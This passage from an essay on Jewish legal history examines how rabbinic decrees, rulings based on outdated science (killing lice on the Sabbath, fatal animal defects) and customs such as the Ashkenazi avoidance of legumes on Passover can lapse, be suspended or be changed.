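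This version allows a different defense of Maimonides. A change that the sages could reverse at any time looks like a suspension of the decree, and he lets a lesser court suspend one. But he allows suspension when people's observance is in danger, and plentiful fruit did not endanger it. The sages' ability to reverse the change fits Abraham's reading better, since a decree that depends on its reason should return when the reason does. If the relaxation came while the Temple stood, a full Sanhedrin may have made it, and that court could have been greater than the first. But then it is unclear what Yohanan still had to vote on.

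The case of the fruit therefore supports Abraham more than Maimonides, but it doesn't refute Maimonides, because no source compares the two courts. Karo and David ibn Zimra, another sixteenth-century commentator, still defended Maimonides's ruling.

### Decrees that lapse without a vote

Even Abraham's view was little help to medieval Jews in France and Germany, who lived under decrees made for other countries and had no high court to vote on them. The tosafists avoided the rule by arguing that some decrees had never applied to conditions like theirs.

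The sages had forbidden people to drink water that had stood uncovered, in case a snake had left venom in it. The tosafists did not worry about such water. They reasoned that the sages had forbidden it only where snakes were common, so there was nothing to repeal. They argued similarly about clapping and dancing on festivals, which the Talmud forbids because someone might repair a musical instrument. People in their day, they said, no longer knew how to make instruments. Karo kept the ban on dancing in his code, but Isserles mentioned the tosafists' argument as a possible reason why people danced and nobody stopped them (Orah Hayyim 339:3).

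In another lecture, *The Thought of Halakha*, Michael Abraham cites the tosafists on a decree that arose from a threat by government agents called *haverei*. The tosafists held that the concern ended once there were no *haverei*. Abraham concludes from such cases that a decree lapses when its reason has entirely gone and nobody expects it to return. This would explain why the decree about the fruit needed a vote to annul it, since Jews expected the Temple to be rebuilt. But applying this rule requires predicting whether the reason will return, and hostile officials can return too.

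The wording of a decree may be a better guide to whether it applies when its reason does not. The decree about the fruit set a distance from Jerusalem and applied to everyone within it, whatever the state of the markets. A ban on water that a snake may have poisoned includes its reason. Michael Abraham reports a similar explanation of the rule against reading by lamplight on the Sabbath "lest he tilt" the lamp to improve the flame. Because the reason is part of the rule, there is room to exempt cases in which the concern cannot arise.

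The lecture describes a responsum in which Asher ben Yehiel went further, holding that an enactment whose reason is clear can be annulled even without a court. This nearly removes the need for Rav Yosef's rule, which required a vote specifically when everybody could see that the reason no longer applied. Asher's approach also works only if people agree on the reason, and Rav and Shmuel, two leading amoraim, disagreed about why gentile oil was forbidden.

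Other authorities refused to let a decree lapse in this way, and gentile cheese was one of their main examples. A common explanation for the ban was that gentiles curdled milk with the stomach lining of animals that Jews may not eat. In some places they used plants instead, so scholars in Narbonne permitted the cheese. But Maimonides records that some of the geonim ruled that the sages had banned all gentile cheese, whatever went into it. Karo adopted this ruling (Yoreh De'ah 115:2). Isserles agreed, but let communities keep the leniency if they had inherited it from early times. As with uncovered water, the disagreement was about the decree's scope, in this case whether it banned an ingredient or a whole category of food.

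### Suspending a rule without repealing it

Maimonides includes safeguards among the rules that any court may suspend in an emergency, because decrees should not be stricter than the Torah itself. He compares the court to a doctor who amputates a hand or a foot to save the patient. The court may break some commandments for a while so that people will later keep them all, and it may flog and punish people beyond what the law allows. The Talmud relates that in the days of the Greeks a court had a man stoned for riding a horse on the Sabbath. Ibn Zimra noticed that the comparison justifies such punishments only if the body stands for the whole Jewish people. He also accepted a second reading, in which the body stands for the commandments and the court gives up some of them to save the rest.

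Michael Abraham thinks that present-day courts can do by suspending laws much of what they lack the power to do by legislating. Maimonides connects suspension with the power to punish beyond the law, and Karo's code gives that power to every court, even one whose judges are not ordained (Hoshen Mishpat 2). Abraham argues that a court could therefore suspend a law today if the public accepted its authority. The suspension could last indefinitely, as long as each generation decided that it was still needed. He adds that a court must not use suspension to disguise a disagreement with the Talmud.

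This limit is hard to enforce, because judges who dislike a law can easily believe that it is causing an emergency. A suspension that every generation renews also has almost the same effect as a repeal. But the original law remains in force by default, so a court needs a reason to keep suspending it. Because judges may not present the suspension as the law, a later court is free to end it.

Michael Abraham gives the example of the ban on marrying more than one wife, which tradition ascribes to Rabbenu Gershom, who taught in Germany around the year 1000. The Torah permits a man to have several wives. Abraham says Gershom imposed the ban for a thousand years to mark it as a suspension of the Torah's law rather than a change to it. Abraham adds that the thousand years have passed and nobody has seriously proposed lifting the ban.

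## Killing lice on the Sabbath and rulings built on outdated science

The Talmud permits killing lice on the Sabbath, and its stated reason is the sages' belief that lice do not reproduce. That belief was never true, whereas the decree about Jerusalem's fruit had a sound reason that later lapsed.

Jews may not kill animals on the Sabbath. Rabbi Eliezer said that killing a louse was no different from killing a camel, but his colleagues disagreed (Shabbat 107b, Sefaria). Rav Yosef explained that both sides derived the law from the rams whose reddened skins covered the Tabernacle. For Rabbi Eliezer, a louse is like a ram because killing either one takes a life. His colleagues applied the ban only to creatures that procreate, as rams do, and Rav Yosef said that lice do not. Abaye objected, citing a well-known saying that God feeds everything from the horned wild ox to the eggs of lice. Rav Yosef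 answered that "lice eggs" was the name of a separate species.

Medieval and later authorities said that lice come from sweat, as Slifkin (2007) notes in *A Note on Nits*. Maimonides' code permits killing lice on the Sabbath but forbids killing fleas, although people believed that fleas also arose without parents, according to OU Torah's *Spontaneous Generation*.

### Lampronti and his teacher

Isaac Lampronti (1679–1756) practiced medicine in Ferrara and headed its Talmudic academy. He had studied medicine in Padua and Jewish law in Mantua under Judah Briel. His encyclopedia of Jewish law, *Pahad Yitzhak*, filled 120 volumes in manuscript. Its entry on trapping animals includes an exchange with Briel about lice. *Jewish Thought and Scientific Discovery in Early Modern Europe* (Ruderman, 1995) examines this exchange.

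In 1668 the Italian naturalist Francesco Redi published experiments with meat and cheese in wide-mouthed flasks. He concluded that rotting matter does not produce insects and only gives them a place to lay their eggs. Marcello Malpighi later reached the same conclusion about insects in plant galls. Lampronti wrote that since scientists had proved that every living thing comes from an egg, a careful person should not kill a flea or a louse on the Sabbath, in case he became liable for a sin-offering. He argued that the sages would have changed their minds if they had heard these proofs, as they had done before. In a passage about how the heavens move (Pesahim 94b), Judah ha-Nasi grants that the gentile scholars seem to be right.

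This resembles Asher ben Yehiel's test for a judge who overlooked an earlier decision, except that Lampronti applied it to the Talmud's own sages.

Briel replied that the research of gentile scholars was no reason to change laws received from earlier generations. Many of those scholars denied the power of the evil eye, for example, but he thought Jewish tradition was right to affirm it. He also believed that the sages had originally held a view of the heavens like Copernicus's, and that gentile astronomers had returned to it many centuries later. He thought scientists knew only the surface of nature, while the sages had received knowledge of its inner workings.

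The astronomical example helps Briel less than he thought. In his account, gentile scholars persuaded the sages to give up a correct view, so the sages were wrong about astronomy at least once. He can still argue that scholars should be slow to abandon a tradition for a new theory. *Spontaneous Generation and an Eighteenth Century Italian Rabbi Physician* notes that historians usually credit Louis Pasteur's nineteenth-century experiments with ending belief in spontaneous generation. But the evidence against it in insects was already strong in Briel's day, and Redi's experiments were easy to repeat with a flask.

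Lampronti praised his teacher's answer but said that a decisor should take the stricter side when in doubt. He also drew the opposite lesson from the passage about the heavens. He argued that the sages would not have given up their astronomy if they had received it by tradition, and concluded that they sometimes spoke from their own reasoning and research. He did not think that Copernicus had vindicated them, since each side in astronomy still had arguments and neither had a proof like those in mathematics. He agreed with Briel about the evil eye.

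Ruderman finds Lampronti inconsistent, because in another entry he defends against the doctors the Talmud's claim that one kidney advises a person to do good and the other to do evil. Glasberg Gail (2016), in *Scientific Authority and Jewish Law in Early Modern Italy*, finds his decisions more consistent. Lampronti readily corrected Rashi, who thought that the windpipe led to the heart and the liver, because dissection showed otherwise. He contradicted the Talmud only when the scientific proofs seemed irrefutable or made the law stricter. He would not contradict the Bible, which speaks of God examining the kidneys.

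Her account fits these three cases, but Lampronti never states such a rule. He says only that he sometimes treats the sages' remarks about nature as human opinion and sometimes as truths that scientists have missed. The lice case also doesn't show whether he would have permitted something because of an experiment, since the science and the preference for strictness both supported forbidding the killing.

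His view did not prevail. According to Torah In Motion's *Chulin 42*, most authorities still permit killing lice even though they accept that lice come from eggs. A reader commenting on Michael Abraham's *Killing a Louse on the Sabbath* claims that most advise against it, and neither source gives a count. VINnews' *Five Ways of Reading a Gemara That No Longer Matches the World* (2026) reports that many later authorities sharply rejected Lampronti's approach, some calling it close to heresy, while others, including important Sephardic decisors, considered it legitimate within narrow limits. The argument became heated again in 2004–5 when Natan Slifkin, a rabbi who writes about zoology and Jewish law, repeated that the old belief was mistaken. He recounts in Rationalist Judaism's *Here Comes Lice Day!* (2013) that most leading haredi rabbis considered this heresy, or at least forbidden to say.

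### Whether the permission needs its stated reason

A decisor can admit that lice reproduce and still permit killing them on the Sabbath if he separates the ruling from the reason given for it. Eliyahu Dessler is the modern thinker most often associated with this approach. AishDas, an Orthodox organization, explains it by distinguishing laws that were based on science from laws that existed before the science used to explain them. For example, the sages learned from observation which injuries kill a man, and they let his wife remarry a year after he suffered one, even without proof that he had died. If medicine now shows that he could have survived the injury, she must wait for proof. With lice, according to AishDas, the permission came first, and the sages later explained it by the science of their day.

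Dessler taught that nobody may say the sages erred, yet Slifkin lists him among the scholars who considered the belief about lice mistaken. Distinguishing the ruling from its explanation makes these positions easier to reconcile, because only the explanation is then mistaken and the ruling remains correct.

Some evidence suggests that the ruling is older than the explanation. Talmudology's *Shabbat 12a ~ Killing Lice and Spontaneous Generation* quotes an early tradition that the school of Shammai forbade killing lice on the Sabbath and the school of Hillel permitted it. That tradition gives no reason, and Rav Yosef lived about three centuries later. By his time the permission was part of ordinary life. Rav Nahman told his daughters to kill the lice and let him hear the sound of their combs.

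But the discussion between Abaye and Rav Yosef suggests that the permission does depend on how lice breed. When Abaye mentioned the eggs, Rav Yosef denied that lice lay them, though he could have replied that the permission was an old tradition and that eggs made no difference. He also argued that the permission did not extend to other crawling creatures because they procreate and lice do not.

Another defense is that the Talmud may not state the real reason for the rule. A correspondent of Abraham's, in *Changes in Jewish Law*, cites Gedaliah Nadel, a modern Israeli scholar who thought the rule about lice concerned psychology rather than biology. The correspondent asks how anyone can know what a law really assumes. This is a fair warning against changing laws hastily, but if it applied without limit, no discovery could affect any ruling, including those that decisors have in fact changed.

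According to Torah In Motion, the Hazon Ish held that the law was fixed when the Talmud closed, and that later authorities may interpret and apply it but not uproot it, even if science would require them to. On this view, the permission to kill lice would stand even if the sages were wrong about lice and had no other reason for the permission. His theory is also known as "two thousand years of Torah", from a Talmudic saying that divides history into periods (Avodah Zarah 9a). By the traditional count, the period of Torah ended in about 240 CE. Michael Abraham calls the theory implausible apologetics. He thinks the rule about lice probably came from an error and, if so, must change.

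Lampronti could accept that the Talmud's law is final and still disagree with the Hazon Ish about lice. He keeps the principle that the ban covers creatures that procreate and says only that lice are among them. On this view the sages made a mistake of fact, like the court that took a cloudy sky for nightfall. But the Talmud states the exemption for lice as well as the principle, and communities have relied on that exemption for many centuries.

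### The infant born in the eighth month

Decisors did change a rule based on another ancient belief, that a child born in the seventh or ninth month can live but one born in the eighth cannot. The Talmud (Shabbat 135a) compares an eight-month child to a stone, which a person may not carry on the Sabbath. Karo ruled that people may not break the Sabbath to save such a child unless its hair and nails are fully formed (Orah Hayyim 330). That exception relied on the Talmud's explanation (Yevamot 80b) that a fully formed baby may be a seven-month child that stayed longer in the womb.

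Modern decisors tell people to break the Sabbath for any premature baby that might live. Some say that nature has changed, and others point to what hospitals can now do. Either explanation lets them keep the principle behind the old rule about babies born in the eighth month, which is that Jews must break the Sabbath to save a life even if they might not succeed. The eighth month mattered only as evidence that the child had no chance, so once doctors know that the child could live, the same principle requires people to help.

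### The fixed list of fatal defects

The rules about fatal defects in animals, the issue in the case of Rabbi Tarfon's cow, developed differently. Maimonides lists seventy such defects and rules that no one may add another, even if medicine shows that it is fatal, or remove one, even if medicine shows that an animal can survive it (*Mishneh Torah, Ritual Slaughter*, 10:12–13). He cites the verse in Deuteronomy that commands Jews to follow what the high court teaches them.

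Some animals and people survive defects listed as fatal. Manning (2012) describes geese that live with clefts in their skulls covered only by a membrane, although a large enough hole in the skull makes a bird forbidden. The Jewish Press (2019) points out that patients live for decades after surgeons cut through their stomachs, while the Mishnah lists a pierced stomach as a fatal defect in an animal. According to Talmudology, the Talmud itself records a dispute about whether a creature with a fatal defect can live longer than twelve months.

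According to Rationalist Judaism (2012), Solomon ben Adret, a leading authority in thirteenth-century Barcelona, wrote in a responsum (1:98) that he would dismiss even a thousand witnesses who had seen an animal with a listed defect live for more than a year. Isaac ben Sheshet warned that accepting the doctors' view would overturn a law given to Moses at Sinai and amount to saying that the Torah is not from heaven. According to Daat Torah's *Rationality and Halacha* (2025), Aharon Feldman justified the ban on Slifkin's books by citing both men as proof that nobody may say the sages erred in science. But both were defending the list of defects, and their argument does not automatically apply to the rule about lice, which the Talmud derives by a comparison with rams.

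Maimonides treats fatal defects differently in humans than in animals. A court trying a killer may need to know whether the victim was already dying, and Maimonides lets doctors answer. ChabadInfo's *Rambam In-Depth* explains that people count as healthy until experts prove otherwise, while the law for animals follows a fixed list. Michael Abraham infers that for Maimonides the expectation of death was only a sign of an animal defect, not the reason for the ban. If so, an animal's survival does not refute the law. Abraham himself is very doubtful that such a tradition existed.

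Rabbi Tarfon's case supports this doubt. If the whole list had come from Sinai and survival had been irrelevant, the sages at Yavneh would not have needed a doctor's report to declare the cow fit to eat. It seems more likely that the sages relied on observation while the law could still change, and that later authorities treated the result as final. This fits the version of the Hazon Ish's theory that ends the formative period in the third century. But The Jewish Press reports him as saying that the list of defects was settled when God gave the Torah at Sinai, which is harder to reconcile with the story.

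Much of the difference between the infant and the animal comes from the form of each rule. The ruling on an infant depends on whether that child might live, so new medical knowledge changes the answer. As Maimonides understands the law, an animal's status depends on whether its defect is on the list, which a butcher can check without keeping up with veterinary medicine.

By this standard, the exemption for lice belongs with the old rule about infants, since Rav Yosef's test is whether a creature procreates, and lice do. Yet most decisors treat the exemption as if it were on a fixed list, perhaps partly because the consequences of a mistake differ. A child can die if people follow a mistaken rule about infants, while people who rely on the Talmud to kill lice sin unknowingly if the permission is wrong. Changing the permission would imply that their ancestors had done so too.

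### Whether "nature has changed" is a claim about nature

The argument of *nishtane ha-teva*, "nature has changed", lets a decisor depart from the Talmud's description of the world without saying that it was wrong. Manning (2015), in *Halacha and Nishtane Hateva*, defines it as the claim that the sages described the facts as they were in their time and that the facts have since changed. VINnews counts three places where the tosafists used the argument. In one, they explain why people in their day considered fish about to spoil dangerous, although the Talmud had recommended it.

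The old belief that babies born at seven months were stronger than those born at eight was never correct, because premature babies do better the longer they stay in the womb. This is true even though a modern hospital may save a baby that would have died in the third century. The American rabbi J. David Bleich suggests that the lice discussed in the Talmud were a different kind from those found today. Rationalist Judaism's *Who's Afraid Of Mice And Salamanders?* replies that there is no indication that human lice have changed, and that medieval and later authorities assumed they were the same. It adds that the Talmud also mentions mice that arise from dirt and salamanders that arise from fire.

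Maimonides would have found it hard to accept that nature had literally changed. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, he argues in the *Guide* that nothing new has appeared in nature since the creation. Yet Michael Abraham recounts that when Maimonides left some Talmudic laws about demons and the evil eye out of his code, his son explained the omission by saying that nature had changed.

Moses Feinstein also used the phrase. According to On the Main Line's *On nishtana hateva* (2005), his son-in-law Moshe Tendler said Feinstein really meant that our understanding of nature had changed. If Tendler is right, Feinstein kept the traditional wording but held a view closer to Lampronti's.

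Isserles makes the argument about the length of pregnancy. The Talmud says that a woman who gives birth in the ninth month always completes the month. In a gloss on the laws of levirate marriage (Even ha-Ezer 156:4), Isserles notes that experience contradicts this, and writes that one therefore has to say that the matter has changed. He offers no evidence that pregnancies used to be different, but infers the change because he trusts both the Talmud and what people can see. He treats the change as a legal presumption that protects the sages from a charge of error.

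The presumption makes the law stricter in some cases and more lenient in others. It made the tosafists more cautious about fish, and it lets people break the Sabbath for an eight-month child. Maimonides's closed list also has both effects, since it forbids some animals that would live and permits some that would die. Michael Abraham wants decisors to follow current science whether the result is stricter or more lenient, but most of those who still permit killing lice choose the lenient ruling despite the science. Decisors seem to prefer established practice to strictness, and to abandon that practice most readily when someone's life or health is at risk.

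They could have used the same presumption to forbid killing lice. A decisor could say that lice came from sweat in Rav Yosef's time but hatch from eggs now, and so reach Lampronti's ruling without accusing the sages of a mistake. The Hazon Ish, by contrast, appealed to a change in nature to preserve an existing law. According to the Jewish Press, he suggested that treatments that once failed may now cure an animal's injuries because nature has changed, but that the list of defects still follows nature as it was when God gave the Torah.

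## Legumes on Passover and the force of custom

Long practice supports the Talmud's permission to kill lice, but it can also forbid what the Talmud permits, such as the rice and legumes that Ashkenazi Jews have avoided on Passover for centuries.

On Passover Jews may not eat leaven (hametz), which is grain that has fermented after contact with water. The Mishnah names five grains that can make matzah, the unleavened bread of the festival: wheat, barley and three usually translated as spelt, oats and rye. The Talmud (Pesahim 35a) explains that only something that can become leaven can become matzah, and that rice and millet decay instead. One tanna, Yohanan ben Nuri, disagreed about rice. But later in the tractate (114b) Rav Huna recommends beets and rice as the two cooked dishes for the Passover meal, and Rava used to look for them because Rav Huna had named them. Rav Ashi concludes from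 Rav Huna's recommendation that nobody follows Yohanan ben Nuri's view.

Maimonides rules that on Passover a person may even knead rice flour with boiling water and cover it until it rises like dough. Golinkin (2015), in *Rice, beans and kitniyot on Pesah*, counts more than fifty early medieval authorities who permitted rice and legumes, together known in Hebrew as *kitniyot*. The count covers these scholars' legal opinions, which did not always match what people around them did. It includes Eleazar of Worms, who died in 1236, although he mentions in a Passover sermon that people do not eat beans and lentils.

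### How the custom began

The earliest evidence for the custom comes from France and Provence. Asher of Lunel wrote in about 1210 that "the entire world" avoided a food that Golinkin identifies as chickpeas, because its name resembled the word for leaven. Samuel of Falaise, in northern France, knew a milder practice, cooking beans only in water that was already boiling, which the Talmud allows even for grain. One manuscript traces this instruction to the mother of a prayer leader in Troyes. Later in the century, Peretz of Corbeil wrote that his rabbis ate no legumes at all on Passover. But his teacher, Yehiel of Paris, ate white beans, as Yeshivat Har Etzion also notes.

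Peretz knew that legumes cannot become leaven, and he thought the early sages could not have believed otherwise, since any schoolchild would know this. He defended the custom as a decree to prevent confusion. People cooked legumes into porridge as they did grain, and in some places baked bread from them, so those who ate bean porridge on Passover might go on to eat wheat porridge. He thought the Talmud could permit rice because everyone in its day knew the law.

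Another explanation, which Eleazar gives in his sermon, is that stray wheat got into the beans. Simhah Emanuel, who published the sermon in 2006, suggests that this happened because farmers grew grain and legumes in the same field in different years.

Golinkin lists twelve explanations for the custom and finds none convincing. His case against the stray-wheat explanation is weak, since he relies mainly on Jacob ben Asher's remark that the precaution was unnecessary. Some later Sephardic scholars, including Hezekiah de Silva in the seventeenth century, stopped eating rice on Passover after wheat turned up in it.

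Golinkin thinks the custom originally applied to every festival, which would explain why nobody could find a good reason for it connected with leaven. Legumes were food for the poor and for mourners, and Manoah, a thirteenth-century commentator in Provence, wrote that there was no joy in eating them. An Italian law book of about 850 permits legumes on Passover and on festivals, which suggests that somebody had doubted they were allowed. But the book was written four centuries before Manoah, and a law book may permit a food that nobody has avoided.

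Some of the first scholars to mention the custom criticized it. Samuel of Falaise supported it but admitted that it came from a mistake. Jacob ben Asher called it an excessive stringency. In the fourteenth century, Yeruham ben Meshulam called it "a foolish custom" unless people meant to be strict with themselves, and said he did not know why they would (translation on Sefaria).

Karo permits legumes (Orah Hayyim 453:1). Isserles adds that Ashkenazi Jews are strict and that one should not depart from their custom. KosherNexus explains that he also limits the custom, so legumes that fall into other food do not make it forbidden, and people may keep legumes at home and burn their oil in lamps. At various times, later Ashkenazi authorities extended the ban to mustard, peanuts, coffee, tea and potatoes, though some who recorded these additions disagreed with them.

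### Why a custom binds

The main Talmudic source is a story about the people of Beishan, or Beit She'an (Pesahim 50b). Out of respect for the Sabbath, they did not travel from Tyre to the market in Sidon on Fridays. Their children told Rabbi Yohanan that their fathers had been able to afford this but they could not. He answered that their fathers had already accepted the custom, and quoted Proverbs 1:8, which tells a son to heed his father's discipline and not abandon his mother's teaching.

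Rabbi Yohanan thus bound the children to a custom they had not chosen, even though they could no longer afford it. The Mishnah discussed on this page gives a different reason for following custom. It tells a traveler not to depart from local practice because doing so could start a quarrel. That is a reason to respect the custom of the place where one lives, whatever one's parents did.

Jurists have offered two further explanations. Some, including Alfasi and Nahmanides, held that a custom preserves an old law after people have forgotten its source. The encyclopedia article *Minhag* argues instead that the public has the power to make law, and cites Hillel's saying that if the people of Israel are not prophets, they are the children of prophets. Yuter (2005), in *The Role of Custom In Jewish Law*, points out that Hillel said this when he had forgotten the law, and relied on the people's practice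 only in that situation.

If a custom is only evidence of a lost law, the custom of avoiding legumes on Passover is weak, because the Talmud still records the law, which permits them. Defenders of the custom need one of the other explanations of why customs bind.

Later authorities often compared a custom to a vow. Someone who adopts a strict practice knowing that the law does not require it has in effect promised to keep it, and a scholar may be able to release him, as from a vow. The comparison explains how a custom can forbid what the law permits, since a person can also vow not to eat permitted food. It fits the people who first adopted the custom better than their descendants, who made no such promise themselves.

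### How far custom overrides the law

The saying that custom overrides the law appears in two discussions in the Jerusalem Talmud. In one (Bava Metzia 7:1), an employer may not make his workers start early or finish late where that is not the custom, even if the law would otherwise allow it. Custom supplies the terms when the two sides say nothing, and most authorities accept this use of the saying in civil law.

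The other discussion concerns *halitzah*, the ceremony in which a childless widow removes her brother-in-law's shoe so she can marry someone else (Yevamot 12:1). Rav reportedly taught that if Elijah came and said that a sandal was invalid for the ceremony, people would not listen to him, because they already used sandals. This is a matter of family law, which private agreement cannot change. But the Mishnah accepts a sandal with a heel, so the custom protected a lawful practice against a new ruling and did not make an invalid ceremony valid.

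The post-Talmudic tractate Soferim limits the maxim to the customs of earnest people and calls a custom with no support in the Torah a mistake in reasoning. In the sixteenth century, David ibn Zimra wrote that a custom cannot annul an established law. In ritual matters, then, a custom can settle a dispute between opinions or add a restriction, but it cannot permit what the law forbids.

Golinkin cites ibn Zimra against the custom about legumes. He also cites Raphael Mordechai Malki, a seventeenth-century scholar in Jerusalem, who held that acting against a known ruling is itself forbidden. Golinkin infers that Jews may not avoid legumes at all. That inference goes too far, because the Talmud permits rice on Passover but does not require anyone to eat it, so a person who doesn't eat it breaks no law.

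### When people may drop a custom

In the Jerusalem Talmud (Pesahim 4:1), Rabbi Avin teaches that if a person avoids something because he mistakenly thinks it is forbidden, the sages will permit it if he asks. If he knew it was permitted and avoided it anyway, they will not. Karo and Isserles both accept this rule (Yoreh De'ah 214:1).

The best-known example also comes from Beit She'an (Hullin 6b–7a). Judah ha-Nasi let its people eat their produce without tithing it. His family protested that he was permitting what his fathers and their fathers had treated as forbidden, according to the translation discussed in Abraham's *The Status of a Halakhic Custom*. Judah answered with the verse about King Hezekiah, who broke the bronze serpent that Moses had made. Nissim Gaon, in eleventh-century North Africa, explained that the people had tithed because they wrongly believed that their town was part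 of the Land of Israel. Maimonides applied the same rule to Jews in Egypt who hurried off riverboats on Friday afternoons. He wrote that if they thought the law required this, scholars should tell them that it did not.

It is harder to say whether the custom about legumes rests on a mistake. Asher of Lunel seems to have thought that chickpeas could become leaven, but Peretz knew that legumes could not and still avoided them. If Golinkin is right about the custom's origin, the first people to keep it weren't mistaken about leaven either. He therefore relies on the claim that most people who keep it today think the law forbids legumes. He offers no evidence for this, and he grants that others keep the custom knowing that legumes are permitted.

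De Silva held that people who avoid rice because they think it becomes leaven need only learn that it does not. In his view, a scholar can release people who know this but chose to be strict, if they express regret, and can release their children more easily still. An earlier authority whom de Silva quotes would not release people who avoided rice in case grain was mixed in with it. De Silva applies the comparison with a vow more consistently, because he allows people to be released even from a stringency they chose deliberately.

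A custom may also be dropped because it causes harm. The law allowed the fishermen of Tiberias to work on the middle days of a festival, but they refused, which left people without fresh fish. Rabbi Imi objected that they were reducing the joy of the festival. The verb in the text is unclear, and commentators disagree about whether he cursed the fishermen or permitted them to fish.

Asher ben Yehiel went further in a responsum (55:10), ruling that people should abandon even a precaution if it could lead to a distortion of the law. His example is the people of Hozai, in Babylonia, who set aside the priests' portion from rice dough, though the law does not require it. Rav Yosef wanted a non-priest to eat it in front of them to show that it was ordinary food (Pesahim 50b–51a). The danger was that they would use rice dough to fulfill the obligation on real grain. Golinkin sees a close parallel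 to the legume custom because it also leads people to think rice is a grain. But he does not mention that Abaye objected at once. According to the Steinsaltz Center's *Pesaḥim 51a-b* (2013), Abaye argued that one should not permit what a community has accepted as forbidden.

A custom may also stop being binding when its community breaks up. An Ashkenazi family in Tel Aviv may have Sephardic neighbors and a Sephardic son-in-law, and following the practice of a Polish town now sets it apart from them. If people must follow custom to prevent quarrels, the family has a reason to give up the practice. But Rabbi Yohanan's verse refers to parents, and a family's ancestry stays the same when it moves. Golinkin reports that the Israeli army's rabbinate once allowed all soldiers to eat legumes on Passover and later withdrew the permission, though he could not find the original ruling in writing.

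### Tzvi Ashkenazi, Jacob Emden and their opponents

Tzvi Ashkenazi (1660–1718), a leading German authority, complained every Passover that he would abolish the custom of avoiding legumes if he had the strength. His son, Jacob Emden, recorded his reasons, which Levin and Reisner (2015) translate in *A Teshuvah Permitting Ashkenazim to Eat Kitniyot on Pesah*. Because people could not fill up on legumes, they had to bake so much matzah that they took less care with the dough. A custom meant to keep them from leaven could therefore lead them to eat it. The poor also could not afford enough matzah, while beans were cheap.

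Ashkenazi never acted on this. His son Emden thought that Ashkenazi wanted most scholars to agree first. Emden also thought his father feared that people would call his court lenient, much as Judah Nesi'ah had feared for his reputation when he refused to permit gentile bread. Emden promised to support anyone who abolished the custom. He argued that the rule requiring a greater court to annul a decree did not protect a practice that caused harm.

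Reform rabbis rejected the custom of avoiding legumes in 1846. Tzvi Hirsch Chajes, a rabbi in Galicia, replied in 1849 in a work attacking the Reform movement. He accepted that the custom reduced the joy of the festival and might even lead people to eat leaven. But he wrote that only a greater court could overturn it, because a custom that had spread counted as "a full law of the Torah". He also described scholars who refused to permit legumes in a year of famine.

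Chajes's argument has a gap because the rule about greater courts compares a later court with an earlier one, and nobody can name the court that banned legumes. Golinkin explains that many later authorities took the custom for an ancient decree because they knew Peretz's defense of it, while much of the earlier literature was still unprinted. Levin and Reisner add that Chajes cited a fifteenth-century opinion that permitting legumes violates the biblical command not to depart from the sages' rulings. But in 1836 he had argued that this command applied only to rulings made while the high court sat.

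Yehiel Michel Epstein gave a better defense. He also called the custom a decree, but stressed that the Jews of Germany, France, Russia and Poland had taken it upon themselves and their descendants. Karo had used the same words from Esther to explain why nobody may dispute the Talmud. If centuries of acceptance can make the Talmud final without a founding vote, they should also be able to make a custom binding on Ashkenazi Jews, even if the original reason for it was poor. But this argument also makes the custom depend on their continued acceptance. Epstein thought they had accepted it with an exception that let a town's scholars permit legumes when the poor were hungry.

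### The Conservative rulings and the Orthodox position

In 1989 Golinkin wrote a responsum for the Israeli law committee of the Conservative movement, which treats Jewish law as binding but open to change. According to Chevrei Tzedek's *the kitnityot dilemma redux*, Matthew Futterman, a rabbi in Ashkelon, had asked whether he could recommend changing Passover customs to unify the Jewish people. Golinkin answered that it was permitted, "and perhaps even obligatory", to eliminate the custom of avoiding legumes. He argued that the custom contradicted the Talmud, spoiled the festival, raised prices, divided families, and made people anxious about rice while distracting them from real leaven. Hammerman (2009) cautioned American readers that the ruling applied only to Israel.

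On December 24, 2015, the movement's American law committee approved two responsa. Levin and Reisner's passed by nineteen votes to one, with two abstentions. Golinkin's, now revised and addressed to all Jews, passed by fifteen to three, with four abstentions. Levin and Reisner voted against it. Rank (2016) explains that a responsum needs only six votes to become an official position, so the committee can adopt contradictory ones. Rabbis still decide for their own congregations.

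The two responsa reach the same practical result by different arguments. Levin and Reisner argue that the reasons for the custom no longer apply, because people now buy rice and beans in labeled packages; they do not rest their case on calling it foolish. They add that beans matter more to the joy of the festival as people eat less meat. On cost, they cite the amora Samuel, who warned merchants raising the price of new pots for Passover that he would teach a more lenient law and let people keep their old ones (Pesahim 30a). They also want a Judaism without unneeded prohibitions. Holzel reports that Levin told the Jewish Ledger they were not instructing anyone to abandon the custom. This may be why they opposed Golinkin's stronger claim, though neither responsum says so.

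Berkowitz, Peltz and colleagues (2016), in *Dissenting opinion*, replied that the main reason to change a custom is that it conflicts with the ethical values of the age, and they saw no such conflict here. They doubted that beans would replace the expensive parts of a Passover meal, and noted that processed legumes would still need supervision. They feared that giving up a practice that felt binding would weaken people's respect for other laws. Their best example was Kol Nidre, the declaration about vows that opens Yom Kippur. A ninth-century gaon called it a foolish custom, yet it has survived because people are attached to it.

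Scholars can change even a custom that outlasts its critics, as they did with Kol Nidre. Most synagogues now recite a version that Rabbenu Tam revised to cover future vows instead of past ones. The dissenters also made exceptions, permitting legume oils with proper supervision and letting vegetarians and vegans eat legumes if their health required it. One dissenter, Baruch Frydman-Kohl, had voted for Levin and Reisner's responsum. Since the committee can approve more than one position, he may have meant only that theirs was legitimate.

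The 2015 rulings did not persuade Orthodox authorities, and the Jewish Journal reported that Orthodox Ashkenazi Jews would keep the restriction. They had long held that the custom binds Ashkenazim but not Sephardim, as the Lubavitcher Rebbe, the head of Chabad Hasidism, described it in a 1986 letter in CrownHeights.info's *Weekly Letter*. Some authorities who accept the custom have resisted extending it. Kook permitted oil pressed from legumes and criticized excessive stringency, but wrote that people should not depart from the custom itself. Moses Feinstein held that peanuts do not count as legumes.

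Shops now cater to both practices. In Israel, hundreds of products are labeled kosher for Passover for those who eat legumes, and by 2015 the Orthodox Union, the largest American certifier, had approved a similar line of products. Much of the American market still follows the custom of avoiding legumes. Tasting Table's *4 Brands Offering Potato Chips That Are Kosher For Passover* reports that the Passover chips on sale in 2026 included brands fried in palm oil to avoid corn and soybean oil.

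Levin and Reisner had heard of many observant Ashkenazi Jews who were giving up the custom, but they had only anecdotes. Conservative congregations differ too. In *Writings from the Rabbis*, Frydman-Kohl and Cutler permit legume oils to all their Ashkenazi congregants, but ask those who want to eat legumes to speak with them first.

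## The Hamburg Temple and the slogan that innovation is forbidden

On October 18, 1818, twenty-eight years before Reform rabbis rejected the custom about legumes, a group of Jews in Hamburg dedicated the New Israelite Temple. Key Documents' *The Hamburg Temple Controversy* lists their plans for the synagogue service: sermons in German, an organ, and a prayer book without many of the passages about a messianic return to Palestine.

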